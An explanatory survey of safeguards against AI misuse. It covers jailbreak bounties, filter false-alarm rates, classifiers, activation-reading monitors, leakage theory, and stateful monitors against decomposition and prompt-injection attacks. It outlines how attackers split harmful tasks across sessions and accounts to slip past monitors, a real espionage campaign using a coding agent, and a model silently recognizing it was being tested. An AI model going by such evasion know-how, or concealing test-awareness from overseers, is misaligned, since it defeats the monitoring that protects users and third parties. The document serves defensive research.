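A system with no real improvement would have done this well one time in four, and the same calculation gives 15% for the final system. Together, the three new designs failed eight times in 993,000 queries, and the chance of a result that good without any real improvement is between 4% and 5%. That is moderate evidence that judging whole exchanges helps. The true uncertainty is larger, because one person can submit many related attacks, and Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half the questions between the earlier and later tests.

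A bounty's results also reflect only the attacks that its participants try. Nobody in the program found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the version with two classifiers. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The savings in computing are much better established than the gain in robustness, which depends on a handful of events. In a like-for-like comparison, the final system reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% of requests with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design to 0.05%. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the reduction look much larger. They measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything.

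### The price of catching everything

Other semantic filters catch most jailbreaks too, but often with many more false alarms. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters against ten published jailbreak methods on seven models. At least one filter could detect nearly every method. The researchers also gave the filters 417 plainly worded harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics:

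| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless request, so its success against jailbreaks does not show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The main finding does not depend on PromptGuard, because o3 also caught most of the attacks. But a company that used any one of the other five filters would still block at least 14% of these harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, o3's error rates would produce about 1,400 false alarms for each true one. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer, since Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Running o3 also took about 250 times as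 long as running LlamaGuard.

Many of the mistakes looked like those of a word list. The filters flagged requests for a poem about the Holocaust and for a history of bomb technology. Xin and colleagues conclude that the filters react to certain word patterns even though they are trained models. A semantic filter can therefore share part of the weakness it is meant to correct if the harmful examples in its training data contain words that the harmless ones rarely do. Anthropic addresses this problem by using the list of permitted content in its constitution to generate harmless examples on sensitive subjects.

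Researchers designed most of the jailbreaks in this study to defeat a model's own refusals, not a separate filter. The high detection rates are therefore weaker evidence than results from a bounty in which people adapt their attacks to the filter.

### The leading models in late 2026

Anthropic made its safeguards much broader in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. The new classifiers, which Anthropic describes as an extension of its earlier ones, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer.

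This made it easier to accept many false alarms. The classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions, and at first diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. Participants in an outside bounty for the cybersecurity safeguards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress toward one in a brief test.

Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. After learning of the report, the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more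 often.

Anthropic says such false alarms are partly deliberate. It sets the classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that are also probably harmless. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to find the serious ones before attackers do.

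In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier. Biology-related interventions fell by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). People could ask about symptoms and lab results much more freely, but the classifier still restricted work that could also help someone make a weapon. The 85% figure does not show how the rewrite affected the detection of harmful requests.

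Anthropic has also automated part of the testing. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October an automated system had matched or exceeded the bounty participants at finding jailbreaks for its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic made that comparison itself, using bounties that ran from April to September 2026. According to its *Announcements*, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and that model too has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

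An exchange classifier is still unlikely to detect a harmful task that someone splits across separate sessions or accounts. Partly for this reason, Anthropic now retains all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

### Translating activations into text

A linear probe scores one kind of harm, which the researchers have to choose in advance. A newer method instead describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn activations into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. They reward both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, since a text that leaves out important information makes the activations harder to recover.

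Anthropic says this indirect check is necessary because nobody knows what the correct description would be. A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. The training does not explicitly reward accuracy or readability, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so in its answers. A filter that read only the answers could not have detected this. The descriptions also included personal facts about users, such as their sex or occupation, which the model had inferred from context. Such a monitor can therefore detect attribute inference that never appears in an answer, but its records may contain sensitive information.

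Anthropic wants such tools mainly to catch the model's own misbehavior rather than misuse by its users. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

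In the same update, from December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

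## Measuring what a series of permitted answers gives away

An exchange classifier decides whether each exchange is permitted or forbidden. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that filters of this kind cannot guarantee safety without making the model much less useful. A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), proposes measuring how much a series of answers increases someone's confidence in a forbidden conclusion.

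### The limits of judging a text by its meaning

The 2023 argument starts with computer programs, which language models often write. Some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer them correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop running. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that every yes-or-no question about what a program computes is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Blocking exactly the programs with forbidden behavior requires answering such a question, so no filter can do it correctly in every case.

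The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. They also prove that, for texts of limited length, a filter that sees only the answer must allow everything or nothing if the model can apply any reversible rewriting to its answer and the reader may know how to reverse it. This result does not apply to filters that also see the request, such as exchange classifiers.

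Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. An algorithm can check a text against a blocklist, so software can enforce the list without error, though the list may miss the harm it was meant to prevent. But any filter that enforces a rule about what programs do makes infinitely many mistakes.

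Infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare, however, and Amer and colleagues stress that their proof does not show that filters are ineffective. They recommend that rules about meaning state an acceptable error rate. They also show that a monitor can sometimes do what a filter cannot, because it can stop a running program just before a listed action, whereas a filter would have to predict the action from the program's text. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove related limits for efficient filters under cryptographic assumptions, but acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways.

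The 2023 paper's argument about assembly applies to both string-level and semantic filters. Someone can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into a forbidden whole, much as the burglar combined a house number with a beach photo. But the person has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret text, because only someone who already knew the text could put the letters in order.

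### Impermissible information leakage

Suppose that someone wants the answer to a forbidden question. Before consulting a model, they give the correct answer a probability of $p_0$, and afterward a probability of $p_1$. Glukhov and colleagues define the impermissible information leakage as

$$p_1 \log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm counts how many times the probability has doubled, and the factor $p_1$ gives more weight to conclusions that the person now finds likely. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, or 3.17 doublings. The first leaks 2.85 bits, but the second leaks only 0.03 because the person still finds the conclusion very unlikely.

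To guarantee safety in advance, a provider needs to know the expected leakage, which is the total leakage across all forbidden conclusions, averaged over the answers the person might receive. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is calculated the same way but also counts harmless conclusions. It can therefore be high even when impermissible leakage is low, as when a model convinces someone of a harmless answer to their question.

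A defense keeps the limit ε over k interactions if

$$\max_{p,\;q_1,\dots,q_k} L(p;\,q_1,\dots,q_k) \le \varepsilon$$

where L is the expected leakage, $q_1$ to $q_k$ are the questions, and p is what the person believed beforehand. The limit has to hold for any k questions and for every starting belief in a set that the provider chooses.

### Eight sealed envelopes

An example shows how information accumulates across permitted answers. Eight sealed envelopes lie on a table, with numbers 1 to 4 in the top row and 5 to 8 in the bottom row. One contains a prize, and each is equally likely to be that one. A model must not reveal which envelope has the prize, but it will answer any yes-or-no question for which the answer would be yes for exactly four of the envelopes. The prize is in envelope 6.

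| Question | Answer | Envelopes left | Chance of number 6 | Leakage so far (bits) | Mutual information so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | All eight | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it in the bottom row? | Yes | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Is it in the left half? | Yes | 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Is the number even? | Yes | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No answer names the envelope, so a filter that blocks the number 6 never acts. A semantic filter that checks each answer separately also allows all three, because each answer alone would leave four possible envelopes. Each answer leaks 0.25 bits by itself, for a sum of 0.75 bits, which is a quarter of what the three answers leak together.

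### How small amounts add up

The 2024 paper's composition theorem is meant to limit the total expected leakage when each answer separately stays within ε:

$$\text{total} \le k\varepsilon + D$$

D measures how much the answers depend on one another once the truth is fixed. It is zero for the envelopes because the prize's location determines every answer. If all eight possible locations are secret, the expected leakage equals the mutual information, and three answers at 1 bit each reach the 3-bit limit exactly. With a stricter limit of 0.1 bits per answer, 30 answers could still leak 3 bits.

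Answers that depend on one another can leak even more. Suppose that the model secretly flips a coin and says, "The number is even if the coin landed heads and odd if it landed tails." In another conversation, it says that the coin landed heads. Each statement alone leaks nothing, because all eight envelopes remain equally likely, but together they rule out four.

The theorem is non-adaptive, which means the defense treats each question without regard to earlier ones. Glukhov and colleagues chose this condition because a person can start a new conversation for every question, leaving the defense with no history. The theorem also takes the list of questions as fixed, so it does not cover someone who chooses each question after reading the previous answer.

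The proof also has a gap. One step treats a sum over the forbidden conclusions as if it covered all conclusions, so the limit can fail when only some are forbidden. Suppose that only number 6 is secret. Someone asks whether the prize is in the bottom row, and then whether its number divides 18, which is true of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Each question has an expected leakage of 1/8 bit, so the theorem's limit for both is 1/4 bit. But if both answers are yes, only number 6 is left. This has a one-in-eight chance of happening and leaks 3 bits, so the expected leakage is 3/8 bit. The step is valid for mutual information, which is never smaller than the expected impermissible leakage. A provider could therefore limit mutual information instead, but this would also restrict harmless knowledge.

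A limit on information per answer also sets a minimum number of answers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive this minimum for someone trying to identify one of K possibilities with an error rate of at most δ. If each answer reveals I bits and the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, the number of answers N has to satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

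If each answer leaks 0.1 bits of information, an attacker needs at least 170 answers to pick out one possibility in a million with at most a 10% chance of error. In experiments on seven models, automated attackers needed about a thousand attempts when they saw only the answers, and a few dozen when they also saw the model's written reasoning. Providers can therefore slow leakage by showing users less.

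### Randomized response and its cost

Glukhov and colleagues construct a defense from randomized response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. With probability t, the user receives the model's answer. Otherwise the user receives an empty response. The defense sets

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\,1\right)$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the most that any single unprotected answer can leak on average. The random choice must not depend on the answer's content. If the defense withheld only sensitive answers, an empty response would itself be a clue.

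Suppose the model would answer any question about the envelopes, including a direct request for the number. The worst answer then leaks 3 bits, so a limit of 0.3 bits per answer means t = 0.1, and users get nothing nine times out of ten. Yet someone who asks 30 times has a 96% chance of getting the real answer at least once. To hold the total to 0.3 bits over 30 attempts, the defense would have to lower the limit to 0.01 bits per answer and answer only one question in 300. Even then, the limit applies to the average leak, and a person who gets the real answer still learns the number.

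If an empty response is worth nothing, the model's usefulness falls in the same proportion as t. A provider could reduce the damage by using the defense only for sensitive subjects, but the 2024 paper also derives a trade-off for any defense that keeps leakage within the limit. An honest user can still learn facts unrelated to the forbidden answer or facts that support permitted conclusions. Someone who asks about baking may lose nothing, while a doctor who needs the same fact as a poisoner can learn little more than ε allows.

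Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, and its limits also add up, so n releases with a limit of ε each have a combined limit of nε, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*. It protects a person's record whatever the reader already knows, but it does not hide facts that would be the same without that person, such as a method for making a poison. The leakage limit does protect such facts, but only against the starting beliefs that the provider has considered.

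### What the person already knows

The same answer can leak very different amounts to different people. Someone who already knows that the prize is in envelope 5 or 6 can locate it on hearing that the number is even, so that answer leaks 1 bit. It leaks 0.25 bits to someone who starts with all eight possibilities, and nothing to someone who has already seen inside envelope 6. A provider cannot see what a user knows. If it prepares for well-informed users, it has to withhold answers that would hardly help anyone else.

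The theory also describes the worst case. In the 2024 conference version of the first paper, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not reliably find the cases that no filter can judge, and that insisting on a guarantee may be "overly conservative". The proofs show what a filter can't rule out, but not how often misuse succeeds.

The follow-up paper provides some experimental evidence. Small language models answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry before and after consulting a larger model guarded by filters. They consulted it through decomposition, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. For biology, average leakage was 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an established jailbreak method. For chemistry, decomposition leaked 0.48 and 0.38, compared with 0.32 and 0.16. The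 difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. The test used only 35 biology questions and 64 chemistry questions, and it was unusually easy to score because multiple-choice questions list every possible conclusion, which open-ended tasks do not.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, object that earlier tests of decomposition used questions that leading models would answer anyway. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the widely used set from which Glukhov and colleagues drew theirs. Glukhov and colleagues kept only questions that their own filter flagged, which partly answers the objection, but a person could have put those questions directly to a model without that filter.

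Brown and colleagues therefore measure uplift, the improvement over what a weak, unguarded model can do alone. They wrote 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and well-guarded models usually refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly. A weak model did little better than guessing alone, but got about half right when it split each question into smaller ones and consulted GPT-5 on those. This improvement is better evidence of real help, though answering a multiple-choice question is still much easier than carrying out a harmful project.

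### Leakage in practice

Some later studies measure leakage of private data, where researchers can check guesses against known answers. Li and colleagues studied software that disguises a company's confidential numbers before sending them to a chatbot. The chatbot's provider sees every disguised request and could try to recover the numbers. The study used artificial companies and a simulated provider that knew how the software worked and what prices and profit margins were typical in each industry. With one kind of disguise, the simulated provider estimated 25.0% of profit margins to within five percentage points after one request, and 59.4% after 16.

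That increase occurred when the software chose a new random disguise for every request. Each disguise gave the provider another rough reading of the same numbers, and combining the readings made the estimate more accurate. When the software reused one disguise, the share of margins the provider recovered was 29.4 percentage points lower. A system using randomized response could likewise repeat its first decision whenever someone repeats a question, but it would have to recognize reworded versions of that question.

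Leakage can occur mostly in the first few steps of a series. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 series of up to 20 steps in systems where several AI agents exchange messages. The average number of protected values disclosed per series rose from 0.02 after the first step to 0.32 after the twentieth, but 60.5% of the disclosures came between the first and third steps, and the study found "no evidence of sustained accumulation". In such systems, multiplying the leakage of an early step by the number of steps would greatly overstate the total.

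Answers can also leak a secret that they never mention or imply. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a random two-digit number and then gave them ordinary tasks, such as listing numbers. With 100 equally likely possibilities, an observer starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. Programs trained on each model's answers reduced this to 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 in the best cases, but only to 6.62 bits for GPT-5.4 nano.

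The leak seems to occur mainly because models avoid the protected number, which makes its absence a clue. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 more forcefully to protect the number made the number easier to infer. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, and the observer had to know how many digits the secret had. A filter that checks each answer for the secret or a hint of it cannot detect this kind of leak. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that preventing it may require mathematical guarantees about how the model generates text.

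To limit what a series of answers gives away, a provider also has to know which answers went to the same user. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study attackers who hide this by sending each request from a new identity. They prove that if the attacker follows a fixed plan and never retries, a useful defense is possible when harmless requests for the same information come from lasting, recognizable accounts, but not when those requests also come from new accounts. If the attacker can keep retrying, no defense lasts even when harmless users have recognizable accounts, unless the provider blocks many harmless requests.

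## Monitoring harmful tasks spread over many requests

A provider could be right to allow every request in a decomposition attack. Sun and colleagues explain that a better classifier for single requests would not solve the problem, because ordinary users ask for the same things as the attacker. Blocking a request may turn away an innocent person, while allowing it may give the attacker a necessary part of the harmful task. An ordinary user and an attacker can even send identical requests and differ only in what they do with the answer.

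Anthropic gives the example on its Alignment Science Blog of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks the same in both cases, and the fraud may be visible only across many clicks. Anthropic therefore developed hierarchical summarization, which starts by summarizing individual interactions.

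A stateful monitor uses evidence from earlier requests to judge new ones, while a stateless monitor judges each request by itself. In their study of uplift, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) also found that detectors that read one prompt at a time largely missed misuse split across several prompts, and that early stateful defenses showed promise. Context can also prevent false alarms. *TwinGate* (2026) cites earlier tests in which stateless filters missed harmful intent spread over several interactions and flagged too many legitimate multi-step tasks.

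### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, in tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

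The attackers launched the campaign unnoticed, but its sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organizations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes this as piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic did not explain in its report which signals it combined, but said it was working on earlier detection of autonomous attacks and on new ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts.

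### Monitors that read one conversation

The simplest stateful monitor remembers only the current conversation. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed several such monitors in 2025, which they called lightweight sequential monitors because small, cheap language models could run them. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe the design and test it again:

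1. When a user message or the output of a tool arrives, the software adds it to a list of all the earlier ones.
2. A language model reads the whole list, but not the assistant's replies, and estimates the probability that the requests serve a harmful goal.
3. If the estimate reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the conversation.

Chen and Joshi's team wrote nine versions of the instructions. Some contain only a request for a probability, while others add a list of harms or eight worked examples. In one version, the model proposes up to five goals that the user might have and estimates the chance that each is harmful, and the highest estimate becomes the score. The software that parses the model's replies also counts any reply containing the word "sorry" as a detection. This is a string-level rule inside a semantic filter, presumably meant for cases where the model refuses to assess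 the material.

Pramod and colleagues ran all nine versions on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The simplest version caught 94% of the decomposition attacks. The four versions with worked examples could not meet the limit because they gave the highest score to 10–31% of the harmless conversations.

The tests also confirmed that monitors work better with memory. On all nine models that ran both kinds, a monitor that read the whole conversation distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones better than one that read only the current message. The confirmation is not fully independent, because the harmful requests came from the dataset Chen and Joshi's team had used to establish the effect.

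Rereading a conversation adds up. If a monitor starts again from the beginning after each of n equally long messages, the amount it reads, measured in messages, is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each new message reads 465 messages over a conversation of 30, about the average length for Pramod and colleagues' decomposition attacks. A monitor that reads each message once reads only 30. A monitor can avoid the rereading by keeping a short record of the conversation. The monitor in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far a conversation has drifted from its subject, what the model has disclosed so far and whether its refusals have softened.

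Such a record may also work better than the full text. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just saw more of the history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. Arike and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that monitors often do better when they see less.

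### Judging what the agent does

An agent reads emails, web pages and files as well as its user's messages, and any of these can contain harmful instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, hoping that the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. Researchers have usually tested monitors for prompt injection separately from monitors for decomposition, but in October 2026 Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a benchmark that covers both.

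It contains about 6,200 transcripts, all at least partly simulated. Gemma 4 continued published test scenarios by writing the agent's replies and inventing the results of its tools, so no real person or system was involved. The researchers tested 17 monitor setups. Fourteen gave instructions to a general language model, and three used models trained as safety classifiers.

Some monitors scored the conversation on whether the tasks so far suggested a harmful purpose. Others scored the agent's latest action, using the rest of the conversation only as context. The table gives results for five setups run on Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Caught" is the share of decomposition attacks flagged at any point, and "caught in time" is the share first flagged during the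 period the researchers defined as the right one. Both shares are measured with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts.

| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | Caught | Caught in time | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation, judged by content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation, judged by the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
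| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |
| Simplest 2025 sequential monitor | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 0.51 |

Judging the action was no better than judging content at telling decomposition attacks from harmless tasks (AUC 0.95 compared with 0.96). In these attacks, the user's requests add up to something harmful and the agent carries them out, so both the requests and the actions provide evidence.

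Every prompt injection transcript in the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless transcripts, in which the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that judges content therefore does little better than chance at distinguishing harmful transcripts from harmless ones, while one that judges actions can detect whether the agent followed the instruction.

Judging content also leads monitors to flag agents that refuse. Pramod and colleagues replaced the agent's first harmful step in the decomposition attacks with a refusal. The content monitor still flagged between 82% and 99% of these transcripts on nine of the ten models that ran it. It usually rated the refusal at least 8 out of 10 for suspicion, apparently because a message declining to help with fraud confirms that the user wanted fraud. Monitors that judged actions almost never flagged the refusal.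 But on most models they had already flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts because of earlier steps, well above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless traffic.

### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor that detects a data theft after the agent has sent the data is of limited use, because nobody can get the data back. Most tests of monitors still give credit for a flag anywhere in a transcript. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first flag came within what they call the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a step that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's final goal.

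In one simulated transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email to a company's employees near the beginning. The window opens at message 25, when the agent decides to send the email, and closes at message 68, when it sends stolen financial information to the attacker. By this definition, a flag on the draft is too early and one on the last message is too late.

All the monitors did poorly on this measure for decomposition. The best monitor using Gemma 4 first copied out suspicious passages, then judged only those passages and the original task. It caught 93% of the attacks but flagged only 50% within the window. The best result with another open model, Qwen3.6 27B, was 54%. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the agent's actions put 95% of its first flags in the window, though the window was usually two messages long.

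Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposition were early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or collecting public information about a private individual. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and one was a mistake. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

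A company that wants to stop attacks might welcome many of these early flags, because the transcripts were harmful and stopping a phishing email at the draft stage protects its recipients. The low scores therefore mean that monitors often flag preparation rather than the first harmful step, and Pramod and colleagues treat the scores as a lower bound on detection. Early flags are a bigger problem when the preparation has an innocent explanation, as when a company's security staff draft a fake phishing email for a training exercise.

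In other ways, the scores are too high. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. When they set it beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the best monitor's score on Gemma 4 fell from 50% to 38%. The start of the window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose it for the decomposition attacks, and when a model from OpenAI labeled 40 of the same transcripts, the two models chose the same message in only 27.

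The 10% limit on false alarms would also be far too loose for most real services. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, it would allow about 1,000 false alarms for each true alarm. Pramod and colleagues also tried a 2% limit, but five of their six main results on Gemma 4 then had no usable threshold. They warn against treating high AUC scores as evidence that these monitors are ready to block real traffic.

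### Comparing requests from different accounts

A monitor that covers only one conversation can miss a task that someone has divided among several accounts. Brown and colleagues measured this by simulating attacks on exercises from cybersecurity competitions. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly all the attacks that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts.

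A provider could look for connections by comparing every new conversation with all the earlier ones, but this would be too slow for live traffic. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues described a stateful monitor that works in four steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the new request with its conversation and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
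3. **Cluster.** The software compares the embedding with the centers of existing groups of similar conversations, called clusters. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Escalate.** If the request is fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

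To find the closest cluster, the software calculates

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; e_t \cdot c_j$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the new request and $c_j$ is the center of cluster j. The product is larger when the two are more alike. If 50,000 earlier conversations formed 500 clusters, the software would need 500 comparisons instead of 50,000.

The escalation rule combines weak signals by adding the k highest suspicion scores in a cluster and comparing the sum with a threshold. It also requires enough of the conversations to exceed a minimum score. Suppose that k is 4, the threshold is 1.6, and the standard monitor refuses a request only at 0.8. Four conversations from different accounts that score 0.5, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.4 would each pass separately. Their sum is 1.8, so the language model would review them together if enough of them also exceeded the minimum score. The model is instructed to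 treat a pattern across separate sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities.

Brown and colleagues mixed the simulated attacks with harmless records of coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
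|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison with the larger amount of background traffic, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks, because the researchers counted a missed attack as detected at the end. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to the standard monitor's, since only the rest had to wait for the language model's review.

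Both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic and the thresholds were stricter. Brown and colleagues say the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but the figures in the table do not clearly show this. The stateful monitor led by 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower level of traffic and by 11 at the higher level, and the false-positive rates differed between the two levels.

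Even the larger test probably had a much higher proportion of misuse than a real service would. It included 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Where misuse is rarer, there would be even more wrongful refusals for each harmful conversation. The policy in the test was also deliberately strict, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it could block legitimate security work.

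Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. Their attempts showed that related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, and that old, ambiguous examples could stay in memory and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to check several related clusters and remove duplicate examples.

Unexpectedly, the monitor also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, because people tended to reuse variations of the same attack even when they switched accounts. More text within one conversation helped only up to a point. Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

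TwinGate is a related defense for traffic that a provider cannot trace to particular users. It compares the apparent purpose of each request with that of earlier ones, and a decision about one request can affect later decisions about similar requests. In its developers' tests, it did substantially better than other stateful and stateless defenses.

Similarity between requests can mislead, however, because a class of students working on the same security exercise might send many similar, slightly suspicious requests from separate accounts. Sun and colleagues proved in August 2026 that the text of requests alone cannot show whether accounts with no visible link are pooling their answers.

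### Evidence from outside the conversation

A provider therefore needs other information, or has to limit what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list several options. Verified identities, payment and account reputation can help link requests to the same person or make new accounts more expensive. Scoped authorization, which permits work only on particular systems or for a particular purpose, can limit the harm a successful attacker could do. Restricted tools and sandboxes (closed environments for running programs) can do the same.

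OpenAI already combines verified identity with scoped access in Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for security researchers. Verified defenders get more capable and permissive models but must protect their accounts better, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass an identity check that includes a government ID. People who do not meet the requirements can still use ChatGPT with standard access.

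According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individual members also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. They may work only on systems and data that they own or have permission to test. Organizations follow a separate procedure and can instead confirm that their login system resists phishing. Published deadlines for individuals have ranged from June 1 to October 1, 2026.

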